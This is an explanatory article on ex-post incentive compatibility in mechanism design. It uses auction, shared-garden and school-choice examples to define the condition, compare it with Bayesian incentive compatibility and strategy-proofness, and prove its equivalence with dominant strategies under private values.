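# Ex-Post Incentive Compatibility: Definition, Pure and Mixed Strategies, and Relation to Dominant Strategies

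## Mechanisms, private information and the times at which a choice can be judged

Ex-post incentive compatibility is a condition from mechanism design, the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for auctions, votes and other collective decisions when participants know things the designer does not. A set of rules meets the condition if each participant does best by reporting their private information truthfully, whatever the others' private information is, provided the others also report truthfully. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, under which truth is best whatever the others report, and stronger than Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which truth is best on average, given each participant's beliefs about the others.

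Making any of this exact takes a small vocabulary. Most of it can come from the sale of one painting.

### A sealed-bid auction as a mechanism

Ann and Ben want the same painting. Each gives the seller a bid in a sealed envelope, and the seller gives the painting to the higher bidder. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. In a second-price auction, she pays the highest losing bid. If Ann bids $70 and Ben bids $40, Ann wins under either format, but she pays $70 in the first-price auction and $40 in the second-price one. Governments award mining leases and public contracts by first-price auction, and search engines sell advertising space by second-price auction, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize.

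Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It consists of the messages each participant may send and a rule that assigns an outcome, often with payments, to every combination of messages. In the auction the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the painting and who pays what. In an election the messages are ballots, and usually nobody pays anything. The designer is not one of the players. Sandholm (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory and Information Economics*, makes the usual assumption that the designer can commit to the mechanism, so the seller can't see that Ann bid $70 and then switch to a first-price auction.

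The seller does not know how much each bidder wants the painting. A participant's private information is called their type. Participant i's type is written θ_i, and the types of all the other participants together are written θ_-i. Ann's type might be 70, meaning that she would pay at most $70. A type can also include other information, such as the result of a geological survey or a bidder's private beliefs about her rivals.

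In a direct mechanism, each participant's message is a report of a type. The second-price auction is an example, since a bid there works as a statement of what the painting is worth to the bidder. The report may be false, as when Ann's type is 70 and she reports 50. Theorists often study direct mechanisms because of the revelation principle, the result that truthful reporting in a direct mechanism can reproduce an equilibrium of any other mechanism.

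Ann's payoff, or utility, is the value of the painting to her minus her payment if she wins, and zero if she loses. When the outcome is uncertain, her expected utility is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of gaining $20 and a 40% chance of gaining nothing gives her an expected utility of $12. Treating dollars as utility is a simplification. Sandholm notes that most people prefer a certain $1 million to a coin flip for $2 million or nothing, although the average is the same. The general theory therefore assigns each outcome a utility number that need not equal its dollar value. The bidders in the examples here are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money.

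### Private and interdependent values

Suppose Ann wants to keep the painting on her own wall, so its value to her depends on her taste. If she learned that Ben would pay $90, or only $10, she might want to change her bid, but the painting would still be worth $70 to her. Values are private when, as here, each participant's payoff from an outcome depends only on their own type.

That example depends on Ann wanting the painting for her own wall. Milgrom and Weber (1982) pointed out in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that a painting no longer fits the assumption if the buyer may resell it later at an unknown price, if part of the buyer's pleasure comes from the other bidders admiring it, or if it may not be genuine. In each case, the painting's value to Ann depends partly on what the other bidders know or like.

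In the opposite case, values are interdependent, meaning that a participant's payoff from an outcome may depend on the others' types as well as on his or her own. The standard example is an auction for the right to drill in an oil field. Each company has paid for its own survey of the same field, and the surveys differ. A company that saw a rival's pessimistic survey would lower its own estimate of the field.

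In Sandholm's formula, each bidder's value is his or her own signal plus a fraction γ, between 0 and 1, of the sum of the others' signals. If two companies' surveys give signals of 40 and 60 (in millions of dollars) and γ is one half, the field is worth 40 + 30 = 70 to the company with the lower signal and 60 + 20 = 80 to its rival. If the rival's signal is 20 instead of 60, the field is worth only 50 to the first company, although its own signal is the same. With γ = 0 the formula gives private values, and with γ = 1 the field is worth the same to everybody, which many authors call a common value.

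Interdependence leads to what economists call the winner's curse. The company with the most optimistic survey tends to bid highest, so winning is evidence that the other surveys were less optimistic. A company that bids as if its own survey were the only relevant information will therefore tend to overpay. Milgrom and Weber mention petroleum engineers who blamed the winner's curse for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

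Private values are easy to confuse with independent types, which means that one participant's type reveals nothing about another's. If a painter has come into fashion, Ann may reasonably take her own enthusiasm as a sign that Ben is enthusiastic too. Their types are then correlated, and her beliefs about Ben depend on her type. But values are still private, because the painting is worth $70 to her whatever Ben thinks of it, and so his type doesn't enter her payoff.

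### Strategies, best replies and equilibrium

A strategy is a plan that covers every type a participant might have. A pure strategy assigns one action to each type, and in a mechanism the action is a message. For example, "bid half of what the painting is worth to me" is a pure strategy that assigns a bid of $35 to a value of $70 and a bid of $20 to a value of $40. Ann knows her own value, but her strategy also covers values she doesn't have because Ben doesn't know which value is hers. To work out what bids he might face, he has to consider what she would do at each value she might have.

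A mixed strategy assigns to each type a lottery over actions. Sandholm uses a small poker game to show why a player might use one. Ann and Ben each put in $1 and get one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen. Ann then either folds, losing her dollar, or raises by another dollar. If she raises, Ben either folds, losing his dollar, or calls by adding another dollar, and the higher card wins. In equilibrium, Ann always raises with an ace or a king, and raises one time in three with a queen. Ben always calls with an ace, calls one time in three with a king, and always folds with a queen.

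Ann's queen is the interesting card. If she raises with it, she loses $2 when Ben has the ace. When he has the king she loses $2 a third of the time and wins $1 the rest of the time, which averages out to zero. The ace and the king are equally likely, so a raise costs her $1 on average, exactly what folding costs. She has no reason to prefer either and can leave it to chance. (Some authors, among them the course notes in Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), describe a mixed strategy as a lottery over whole plans. For a participant who acts only once, the two descriptions come to the same thing.)

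A best reply is a strategy that gives a participant the highest expected utility attainable against the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which each strategy is a best reply to the rest. Some games have no such equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

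A dominant strategy meets a much stronger condition, since it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the others do. In the second-price auction with private values, bidding one's true value is dominant. Suppose Ann, who values the painting at $70, bids $80 instead. This changes the result only if Ben bids between $70 and $80, and then she wins the painting at a price above what it is worth to her. Bidding $60 changes the result only if Ben bids between $60 and $70, and then she loses a painting she could have had for less than $70. Ann can work this out without any idea of what Ben will bid.

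The first-price auction has no dominant strategy because Ann's best bid depends on Ben's. It is just above $20 if he bids $20 and just above $45 if he bids $45.

A Nash equilibrium need not involve dominant strategies even when they exist. Suppose Ann and Ben are the bidders in a second-price auction for a painting that neither can value at more than $100. Ben always bids $100 and Ann always bids nothing. Ben gets the painting for free, so he can't do better. Ann could win only by paying $100, and the painting can't be worth more than that to her, so she can't do better either. This equilibrium depends on each of them correctly expecting the other to stick to the plan, an expectation that a bidder with a dominant strategy doesn't need.

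### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Whether a strategy is good depends on what its user knows at the time, and game theorists distinguish three such times. Ex ante, participants don't know any types, including their own. At the interim stage, each participant knows only their own type. Ex post, everyone knows every type.

Suppose Ann and Ben bid in a first-price auction, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, independently of the other's. Both bidding half their value is a Nash equilibrium. If Ben bids this way and Ann, whose value is $70, bids b, she beats him with probability b/50. Her expected utility is then (70 − b) × b/50, which is highest at b = 35.

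| Time | Does Ann know her own type? | Does she know Ben's? | What counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | No | No | Average over both types | About $16.67 |
| Interim | Yes (70) | No | Average over Ben's types, given hers | $24.50 |
| Ex post | Yes (70) | Yes (say 40) | Payoff at the actual types | $35 |

The ex ante and ex post stages don't have to be real events. Card players do sit at the table before the deal, and oil companies may start from the same public information before they send out their geologists. But Ann didn't start out with no taste in paintings and then draw one at random. Sandholm gives such cases an interim interpretation, in which participants know their types from the start and the ex ante stage is at most a convenient fiction. The ex post stage is often hypothetical as well. It is used to check whether anyone would want to change strategy if all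 the types were revealed and the others' strategies stayed fixed.

Ex ante and interim evaluation are equivalent for choosing a strategy. The ex ante average is a weighted sum of the interim averages, one for each type, and Ann can choose her bid at each value separately. So a plan that is best ex ante is also best for every type that has some chance of occurring. But the stage can matter for other decisions, such as whether to take part. Suppose the seller charges both bidders $10 to enter. Before Ann knows her value, the auction is worth about $16.67 to her, so she would agree to the fee. If she learns that her value is $30, the auction is worth only $4.50 to her and she would refuse. The stage also matters when judging whether an arrangement is good for the people in it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts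 of efficiency that differ partly in the stage at which one measures people's welfare.

The gap between interim and ex post is larger. Ann's bid of $35 was the best she could do without knowing Ben's value. If she learns that his value is $40, so that he bids $20, she will wish she had bid $21 and kept $49 instead of $35. If his value is $90, he bids $45 and wins, and she will wish she had bid $46. In the second-price auction, when both bid their true values, she has no such regrets. If his value is $40, she wins and pays $40, and no other winning bid would have lowered the price. If his value is $90, she loses, but winning would have cost her $90, more than the painting is worth to her.

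"Ex post" concerns types and does not imply that anyone knows the others' actions. In the poker game, Ben could see through the back of Ann's card and know that she holds the queen, but still not know whether she is about to raise. Someone can also see an action without knowing the type behind it. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2025) describes online auctions in which some participants listen in on the network for incoming bids. Such an eavesdropper sees a bid of $35 but not the value that led to it. The paper treats leaks about types and leaks about actions as distinct concerns.

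## The definition of ex-post incentive compatibility

When Ann and Ben bid their true values in a second-price auction, neither regrets their bid after learning the other's value. Ex-post incentive compatibility formally requires a direct mechanism to have this no-regret property, whether values are private or interdependent.

A direct mechanism consists of an outcome rule q and a payment rule t. Both take the participants' reported types as input. In an auction, the outcome rule returns the name of the person who gets the painting, and the payment rule returns an amount t_i for each participant i to pay. Let θ stand for everyone's true types together, so that θ = (θ_i, θ_-i), and let u_i(x; θ) be what outcome x is worth to participant i when those are the true types. The mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible if

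u_i(q(θ_i, θ_-i); θ) − t_i(θ_i, θ_-i) ≥ u_i(q(θ_i', θ_-i); θ) − t_i(θ_i', θ_-i)

for every participant i, every true type θ_i, every alternative report θ_i' and every combination θ_-i of the others' types.

The left side is i's payoff from telling the truth, which is the value of the resulting outcome minus the payment. The right side is i's payoff from reporting θ_i' instead. The θ after each semicolon is the same on both sides because a lie can change who gets the painting and at what price, but not what the painting is worth. θ includes everyone's types because, with interdependent values, the others' information affects what the painting is worth to i.

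In the formula, θ_-i stands for the others' reports inside q and t, and for their true types after the semicolon. The same symbol is used for both, so the formula is written for the case where the others are truthful. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, also define a stronger condition, which uses separate symbols for the others' reports and types and under which truthful reporting must be best for every combination of the two. They call such a mechanism "strongly ex post incentive compatible". It is also called ex post strategy-proof.

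The inequality must hold separately for each θ_-i, so a gain at one combination of types can't make up for a loss at another, and no probabilities over types are needed. Checking whether truthful reporting is best on average would instead require weighting each θ_-i by how likely participant i thinks it is, so the answer could change with i's beliefs. McLean and Postlewaite require the inequality only at combinations of types that have some chance of occurring, so in their version probabilities determine which combinations to check but not how much each one counts.

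One reason to want ex-post incentive compatibility is that bidders may spy on each other. If truthful reporting is best only on average, a bidder who learned her rivals' types might do better by lying, so she might pay for that information. The designer would then face bidders whose beliefs differ from those the mechanism was designed for. If the mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible, nothing a bidder could learn about her rivals' types would make her want to change her report, so the designer can ignore the problem.

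### Ex post equilibrium

The inequality applies to direct mechanisms. For other mechanisms, theorists use the more general idea of an ex post equilibrium. Let σ_i be participant i's strategy, so that σ_i(θ_i) is the message i sends when his or her type is θ_i. Let U_i(m; θ) be i's payoff, after payments, when the messages are m and the true types are θ. The strategies form an ex post equilibrium if

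U_i(σ_i(θ_i), σ_-i(θ_-i); θ) ≥ U_i(m_i, σ_-i(θ_-i); θ)

for every participant i, every type profile θ and every message m_i that i could send. If some strategies are mixed, both sides are averages over the lotteries, but the types stay fixed.

Strategies form an ex-post equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium at every type profile, so no player would want to change their action after learning the others' types. A direct mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible when truthful reporting by everyone is an ex-post equilibrium.

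An ex post equilibrium requires more than a Nash equilibrium at each type profile taken separately. If Ann and Ben both knew all the types, Ann could choose her message based on Ben's type as well as her own. In an ex post equilibrium, her message can depend only on her own type, but it must be a best reply whatever Ben's type is.

### An auction that satisfies the condition

Suppose now that Ann and Ben might each resell the painting, so their values are interdependent. Ann's value is θ_A + βθ_B and Ben's is θ_B + βθ_A, with β = 1/2. This is Sandholm's formula for interdependent values with two bidders. Types lie between 0 and 1, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. Each bidder reports a type, and the higher report wins. The winner pays 1 + β = 1.5 times the loser's report. A coin toss settles ties.

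Suppose Ann's type is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6. The painting is worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 to Ann. If both report truthfully, she wins, pays 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and gains 0.2. Any other report above 0.6 would give her the same result, since the price depends only on Ben's report. If she reported below 0.6, she would not get the painting and would gain nothing.

The painting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 to Ben. To win, he would have to report more than 0.8, and he would then pay 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. He would lose 0.2, so he is better off reporting truthfully and not getting the painting.

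The general proof is short. Suppose Ben reports truthfully. If Ann wins, her payoff is

(θ_A + βθ_B) − (1 + β)θ_B = θ_A − θ_B,

whatever report she won with. If she loses, it is zero. So she wants to win when her type is higher than Ben's and to lose when it is lower, and a truthful report does both. If the types are equal, she gets zero either way. The same argument works for Ben. It doesn't use anybody's beliefs, and it holds for any β that isn't negative. With β = 0, the auction is an ordinary second-price auction with private values.

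Ann pays 0.9, which is what the painting would be worth to her if her type were 0.6, the point at which she stops winning. A lower price could make misreporting profitable. For example, if the winner paid the loser's report, as in an ordinary second-price auction, Ben could report 0.9 and pay 0.8 for a painting worth 1.0 to him.

An ordinary second-price auction does work if the bidders adjust their bids. If each bids one and a half times his or her type, Ann bids 1.2, Ben bids 0.9, and Ann wins and pays 0.9 as before. These bidding strategies are an ex post equilibrium of the ordinary auction, and the direct mechanism applies the same multiplication to the bidders' reported types.

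Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, give an example that isn't an auction. With two participants, it amounts to the following. Two neighbours are planning a shared garden. Each unit of garden is worth θ_i + βθ_j to neighbour i, and a garden of x units costs x²/2. If β is again 1/2 and the types are 0.8 and 0.6, a unit is worth 1.1 to one neighbour and 1.0 to the other. The best size for the two of them together is then 2.1 units, where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to both. In general, the best size is (1 + β)(θ_i + θ_j). The planner builds a garden of that size according to the reports, and charges neighbour i

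(1 + β)(βθ_iθ_j + θ_i²/2),

also calculated from the reports.

If the neighbour whose type is 0.8 reports truthfully, she gets a garden worth 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31 to her and pays 0.84, for a net gain of 1.47. If she reports 1.0, she gets a bigger garden worth 2.64 but pays 1.20, so her net gain falls to 1.44. If she reports 0.6, the garden is worth 1.98 and she pays 0.54, so her net gain is again 1.44.

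To see why this works for all types, suppose that neighbour i reports r while the other is truthful. The part of i's payoff that depends on r is (1 + β)(θ_i r − r²/2). The terms containing the other neighbour's type cancel out, as they did in the auction. This expression has its only maximum at r = θ_i, so every false report gives i a lower payoff than the truth, whereas in the auction many false reports give the same payoff.

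### An auction that does not

The first-price auction is not ex-post incentive compatible. As in the earlier example, suppose each bidder bids half of his or her private value, but values run from 0 to 1 instead of from $0 to $100. In the corresponding direct mechanism, bidders report their values, and the bidder with the higher report gets the painting and pays half of that report.

Suppose Ann's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. Ann reports truthfully, wins, pays 0.4 and keeps 0.4. But Ben's bid was only 0.2, so if she had reported 0.42, she would still have won, paying 0.21 and keeping 0.59. For these values and this misreport, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 and the right side is 0.59. One such violation is enough to show that the mechanism isn't ex-post incentive compatible.

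Reporting truthfully is still best for Ann on average. Her expected payoff is 0.32 if she reports truthfully but only about 0.25 if she reports 0.42, because she would often lose to Ben when his value is above 0.42.

No pure strategies form an ex post equilibrium in the first-price auction. In such an equilibrium, the winner must never be able to bid less and still win, so the two bids would have to be equal at every combination of values. Ann's bid can't depend on Ben's value, nor his on hers, so both would always have to bid the same fixed amount. If that amount is zero, either of them could win for sure by adding a cent. If it is more than zero, a bidder whose value is below it might win the coin toss and overpay.

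### What the condition leaves out

A mechanism can satisfy the inequality and still be a bad one. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, studies how to give a good to the member of a community who values it most, without using payments. He points out that always destroying the good is trivially ex-post incentive compatible, because no report changes the outcome.

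The painting may also go to the bidder who values it less. Suppose β is 2 instead of 1/2 in the auction above, Ann's type is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6. The painting is then worth 2.0 to Ann and 2.2 to Ben, but Ann still wins if both are truthful. She pays 1.8 and gains 0.2, while Ben would have to pay 2.4 to win, so neither wants to lie. McLean and Postlewaite give a condition that excludes such cases. An increase in a bidder's type must raise that bidder's own value by at least as much as it raises anyone else's, which in this auction means that β can't be more than 1.

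Ex-post incentive compatibility also doesn't guarantee that people gain from taking part. Suppose the seller charges each bidder an entry fee of 0.3. The fee lowers both sides of the inequality equally, so the auction remains ex-post incentive compatible. But with β back at 1/2, Ann is 0.1 worse off than if she had not taken part, and Ben is 0.3 worse off. McLean and Postlewaite therefore define a separate requirement, ex post individual rationality, under which nobody's payoff may be negative at any combination of types that can occur. They also treat the mechanism's budget separately. In the garden example, the neighbours pay 0.84 and 0.63, a total of 1.47, for a garden that costs about 2.2, so the remaining 0.7 or so must come from someone else.

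The inequality covers only one liar at a time, so it doesn't rule out collusion. In the auction with β = 1/2, Ben gets nothing from a truthful report of 0.6. If he reports 0 instead, he still gets nothing, but Ann's price falls from 0.9 to 0. She can pay him some of the 0.9 she saves, leaving both better off at the seller's expense. This weakness is hard to remove even from mechanisms in which truth is a dominant strategy. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) reproduces a theorem by Green and Laffont that if a community wants to carry out a public project whenever its total value is positive, no system of payments can ensure that groups never gain by lying together. When values are interdependent, truth may stop being Ann's best report once Ben lies, even if they aren't colluding.

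A truthful equilibrium may not be the only equilibrium. The second-price auction has a lopsided equilibrium in which Ben always bids the maximum and Ann always bids nothing, and the auction with β = 1/2 has a similar one. If Ben always reports 1 and Ann always reports 0, she could win only by tying with him and winning the coin toss, and she would then pay 1.5, the most the painting could be worth to her. So this is also an ex post equilibrium. Ben wins even when his type is 0.1 and Ann's is 0.9, although the painting is then worth 0.95 to her and 0.55 to him. Chung and Ely (2019) note that most of the other equilibria of auctions like this one are inefficient.

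Full implementation is a stronger goal, which requires every equilibrium of the mechanism to give the intended outcome. *Ex post implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2008) shows that full implementation in ex post equilibrium requires a condition called ex post monotonicity, which is also sufficient in economic settings. Roughly, whenever a pattern of lies would lead to the wrong outcome, the designer must be able to offer someone a reward for exposing it that nobody would want to claim if the reports were true. An auction of a single object with interdependent values satisfies this condition. The garden mechanism needs no such reward as long as values aren't too interdependent. In their 2009 paper, Bergemann and Morris show that if β is below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of participants, truthful reports are the only ones that rational participants could send, whatever they believe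 about each other. For two neighbours, this means any β below 1.

### Where the idea and its names come from

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the problem of incentive compatibility to Paul Samuelson, who conjectured in 1954 that no mechanism could provide a fully efficient level of public goods, because each person has a selfish interest in pretending to care less about them than he or she does. Leonid Hurwicz coined the term "incentive compatibility". Dasgupta and colleagues credit it to his 1972 paper and see a hint of it in one from 1960. Later accounts differ over which modern condition his idea corresponds to. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), it means that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, while Häfner and colleagues cite his 1972 paper as a source of ex post equilibrium.

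The other source they give is Dasgupta and colleagues, who use their own terms. Dasgupta and colleagues call a mechanism "straightforward", or "cheatproof", if truth is a dominant strategy in it. If truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium at every combination of characteristics, they speak of truthful implementation in Nash strategies. This second condition is the inequality at the start of this section for the case of private values, since each person's preferences in their model depend only on his or her own characteristics. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent in this case.

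Terms for incentive compatibility based on beliefs appeared at about the same time. Dasgupta and colleagues use "Bayesian" for mechanisms in which each person maximises expected utility given beliefs about the others. Among the studies of such mechanisms, they list an earlier version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and incomplete information* (1979). The now standard term is in the title of a companion paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*. In 1983, Holmstrom and Myerson compared ways of judging efficiency at different stages and called the ex post condition "uniform incentive compatibility".

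Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean extended the condition to interdependent values in a 1985 paper on maximizing a seller's revenue from an object. According to McLean and Postlewaite, the paper's mechanism was the earliest ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent values to show the role of monotonicity, the requirement that a higher type never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Truthful reporting was generally not a dominant strategy in the 1985 mechanism, because each bidder's value depended on what the others reported, but under certain conditions it was what McLean and Postlewaite call an ex post Nash equilibrium. Ausubel, Dasgupta and Maskin, and Perry and Reny revived the idea around 2000 to design efficient auctions for bidders with interdependent values.

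## Private values: when it is the same as having a dominant strategy

If values are private, a direct mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible exactly when it is strategy-proof. This follows almost directly from the two definitions, and Dasgupta and colleagues' equivalence theorem is a version of it.

With private values, u_i(x; θ) shrinks to u_i(x; θ_i), and the inequality for ex-post incentive compatibility becomes

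u_i(q(θ_i, θ_-i); θ_i) − t_i(θ_i, θ_-i) ≥ u_i(q(θ_i', θ_-i); θ_i) − t_i(θ_i', θ_-i)

for every i, θ_i, θ_i' and θ_-i. For strategy-proofness, let r_-i stand for the others' reports, true or false. The condition is

u_i(q(θ_i, r_-i); θ_i) − t_i(θ_i, r_-i) ≥ u_i(q(θ_i', r_-i); θ_i) − t_i(θ_i', r_-i)

for every i, θ_i, θ_i' and r_-i.

With private values, the others' true types don't affect i's payoff, so they don't appear in the strategy-proofness inequality. In the ex-post inequality, θ_-i appears only inside q and t, as the others' reports. In a direct mechanism, the others can report exactly the types they can have, so θ_-i and r_-i range over the same set. The two conditions are therefore the same inequalities in different notation.

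Suppose Ann and Ben can each value the painting at $40, $70 or $100. Ann has three possible types and two lies for each, and Ben has three possible types, so ex-post incentive compatibility gives her 18 inequalities. Strategy-proofness also gives her 18, with Ben's three reports in place of his three types. With interdependent values, the counts no longer match. *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) states a condition that covers every pairing of a true type and a report for Ben, which would give Ann 54 inequalities.

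The proof also requires the ex-post inequality to hold at every combination of types, including those that never occur. McLean and Postlewaite's version requires it only at combinations that can occur, and then the equivalence can fail. Suppose Ann and Ben both value a painting at $70 if the painter is in fashion and at $40 if not. If their reports match, the seller gives the painting to one of them by coin toss. If the reports differ, the seller fines each of them $100. At both combinations that can occur, Ann does best to tell the truth if Ben does. But if both values are $70 and Ben reports $40, Ann is fined $100 if she tells the truth, while reporting $40 gives her an even chance of getting the painting for free.

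### A rival who lies

In the second-price auction, suppose that Ann's value is $70 and Ben's is $40, but Ben reports $65. Ann reports $70, wins and pays $65. Ben's lie cuts her gain from $30 to $5. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this loss, but it does mean that no other report would earn her more. She faces the same choice as if Ben were honest and had a value of $65, and the ex-post inequality already implies that reporting truthfully in that case does at least as well as any other report.

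Roughgarden (2010), in *How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, describes a bidder in such an auction as facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ben's report sets the price at $65, and Ann's report only determines whether she accepts. If she reports truthfully, she accepts when the price is below her value and refuses when it is above, which is best for her wherever the price came from.

Nisan, in a chapter on mechanism design for computer scientists, proves that in every strategy-proof mechanism with private values and payments, the others' reports fix a menu with one price for each outcome that agent i could bring about, and a truthful report gives i the best item on that menu. If two of i's reports led to the same outcome at different prices, the type who was supposed to send the report with the higher price would send the one with the lower price. If a truthful report didn't give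 i the best item, i would send whichever report did.

So far Ben has sent one definite report, but checking definite reports is enough even if he chooses his report at random. Let D(r_-i) be the left side of the strategy-proofness inequality minus the right side. This is i's gain from telling the truth instead of a particular lie when the others report r_-i. If the others send r_-i with probability p(r_-i), the expected gain from telling the truth is the sum of p(r_-i) × D(r_-i) over all their possible reports. Strategy-proofness means that no term in the sum is negative, so the expected gain isn't negative either. The argument is the same whether the probabilities come from Ben choosing at random or from Ann's uncertainty about him.

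The table gives Ann's gain in dollars when her value is $70 and Ben is equally likely to report $40, $65 or $75.

| Ann's report | Ben reports 40 | Ben reports 65 | Ben reports 75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 70 (true) | 30 | 5 | 0 | 11.67 |
| 80 | 30 | 5 | −5 | 10.00 |

Each entry in the middle row is at least as high as the entries above and below it, so the row's average is at least as high as the other rows' averages, whatever the probabilities. Ann can't gain by randomising her own report either, because her expected payoff would be an average of payoffs no higher than the one from reporting truthfully.

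### Messages that nobody sends

The proof relies on the other players being able only to report a type. In other mechanisms, they may have messages that no type sends in equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium requires Ann's strategy to be a best reply only to messages that some type of Ben sends, while dominance requires it to be a best reply to every message Ben could send.

Suppose the second-price auction, in which Ann and Ben may bid anything from $0 to $100, also lets them send the message "reverse" instead of a bid. A bidder who sends it gets nothing and pays nothing. The other bidder then gets the painting free by bidding below $50, and gets nothing by bidding $50 or more. If both send "reverse", the seller keeps the painting.

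Bidding one's true value is still an ex post equilibrium. If Ben bids his true value, whatever it is, Ann does best by bidding hers for the usual reasons, and sending "reverse" would give her zero, which is never more than a truthful bid gives her. But truthful bidding is no longer dominant. If Ben sends "reverse" and Ann bids her true value of $70, she gets nothing, while a bid of $40 would have won her the painting for free. She has no dominant strategy, since $70 is the only bid that does best against every ordinary bid Ben could make.

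Ben can never gain by sending "reverse", and sometimes he loses by it. He might still send it out of spite or by mistake, and the ex post equilibrium does not protect Ann if he does.

If the seller removes "reverse" from the list of messages, the equilibrium strategies are dominant again. For games where each player acts once and values are private, Nisan proves that deleting every action that no type takes in a pure-strategy ex post equilibrium always makes the equilibrium strategies dominant. Each action left to Ben is the equilibrium action of some type of his. Because the equilibrium is ex post, Ann's strategy is a best reply to that type, and therefore to the action, whichever type takes it. The last step needs private values, since otherwise Ben's true type would matter to Ann as well as his action.

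The same argument shows that when values are private, a designer who requires only ex post equilibrium cannot achieve any outcomes beyond those achievable in dominant strategies. If a mechanism has an ex post equilibrium in pure strategies, deleting the unused actions and applying the revelation principle gives a strategy-proof direct mechanism with the same outcomes and payments.

Suppose that an auction has an ex post equilibrium in which the painting goes to the bidder who values it most and losers pay nothing. If values can be any amount from $0 to $100, the winner must pay the second-highest value. For example, suppose Ben's value is $40. If Ann had to pay $50 to win, she would regret winning with a value of $45. If she had to pay $30, she would regret losing with a value of $35. Brown University's *EPIC Ascending Auctions* (2025) extends this conclusion to sales of several goods, where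 each winner pays an amount equal to the loss that his or her presence causes the other bidders.

### Other equilibria of a direct mechanism

Bergemann and Morris (2008) wrote that ex post equilibrium and dominant strategy equilibrium are equivalent when values are private. Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, objects that the equivalence holds for truthful reporting in a direct mechanism but not for equilibria in general. Even a direct mechanism can have an ex post equilibrium in which the strategies aren't dominant, because its participants may never use some reports.

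The lopsided equilibrium of the second-price auction, in which Ben always bids $100 and Ann always bids $0, is of this kind. Ben never uses his other bids, and Ann's strategy does badly against most of them. Deleting the unused bids makes these strategies dominant too, but only trivially, because each bidder has just one bid left.

Hagiwara gives another example from school choice. Mia and Leo are applying to two schools, North and South, with one place each. North gives priority to Leo, and South gives priority to Mia. Under the tentative acceptance rule, each student applies to his or her first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority, and a rejected student applies to the next school on the list. Listing the schools in one's true order is a dominant strategy. But suppose that Mia always lists South first and Leo always lists North first, whatever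 they really want. Mia can't get into North, because Leo has applied there and has priority, and Leo likewise can't get into South. So neither can gain by changing lists. If Mia prefers North and Leo prefers South, both get their second choice, although honest lists would have given both their first.

Hagiwara's interest in such cases comes from laboratory experiments. Cason and colleagues (2006) tested the pivotal mechanism, a strategy-proof way of deciding on public projects, and found that some subjects didn't play their dominant strategies but often still reached a Nash equilibrium. A strategy-proof rule may therefore lead to a bad outcome if its direct mechanism has bad equilibria. Saijo and colleagues had already studied rules that a single mechanism can implement both in dominant strategies and in every Nash equilibrium. Their theory assumes that players know each other's preferences,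 but the experimental subjects knew only their own, so Hagiwara replaces Nash equilibrium with ex post equilibrium.

The resulting requirement, double implementation, is that some mechanism has a dominant strategy equilibrium, and that all its dominant strategy equilibria and all its ex post equilibria give the outcome the rule prescribes. Hagiwara proves that a rule meets this requirement if and only if it is strategy-proof and every ex post equilibrium of its direct mechanism gives the right outcome. If a rule fails this test, a mechanism with a different set of messages can't doubly implement it either.

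The second-price auction fails because of its lopsided equilibrium. The tentative acceptance rule fails in the example of Mia and Leo, but whether it fails in other cases depends on which preferences are possible. Suppose Mia might also be someone who wants North and prefers no school to South. That Mia won't list South first. When she lists only North, a Leo who prefers South can get in by asking for it, so he no longer has a reason to list North whatever his preference. In Hagiwara's example, adding this type eliminates the bad equilibrium, and the rule passes. Hagiwara leaves open which sets of preferences make it pass in general.

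### Auctions in which bidders can react

Suppose Ann and Ben bid for the painting out loud. Either may call any amount above the current bid, and the last to call wins and pays that amount. Values again run from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars, and Ann's is 0.95. If both raise in small steps and stop at their own values, neither could gain more than about one step by doing anything else, whatever the other's value is. These strategies are therefore an ex post equilibrium, apart from the size of the step.

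But Ben may instead plan to quit if Ann opens at 0.9 and otherwise to keep raising up to 1. Against this plan, Ann loses the painting and gains nothing if she raises in small steps up to 0.95, whereas opening at 0.9 wins it and gains her 0.05. Raising in small steps is therefore not dominant, however small the steps are.

Brown University's *SAAs (Before the EPIC Auction Design Recipe)* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a rival drives the price up to $1,000 if you bid before it reaches $10 but quits at $10 if you wait. According to the notes, this isn't so strange, since early bidding may create excitement that drives up the price.

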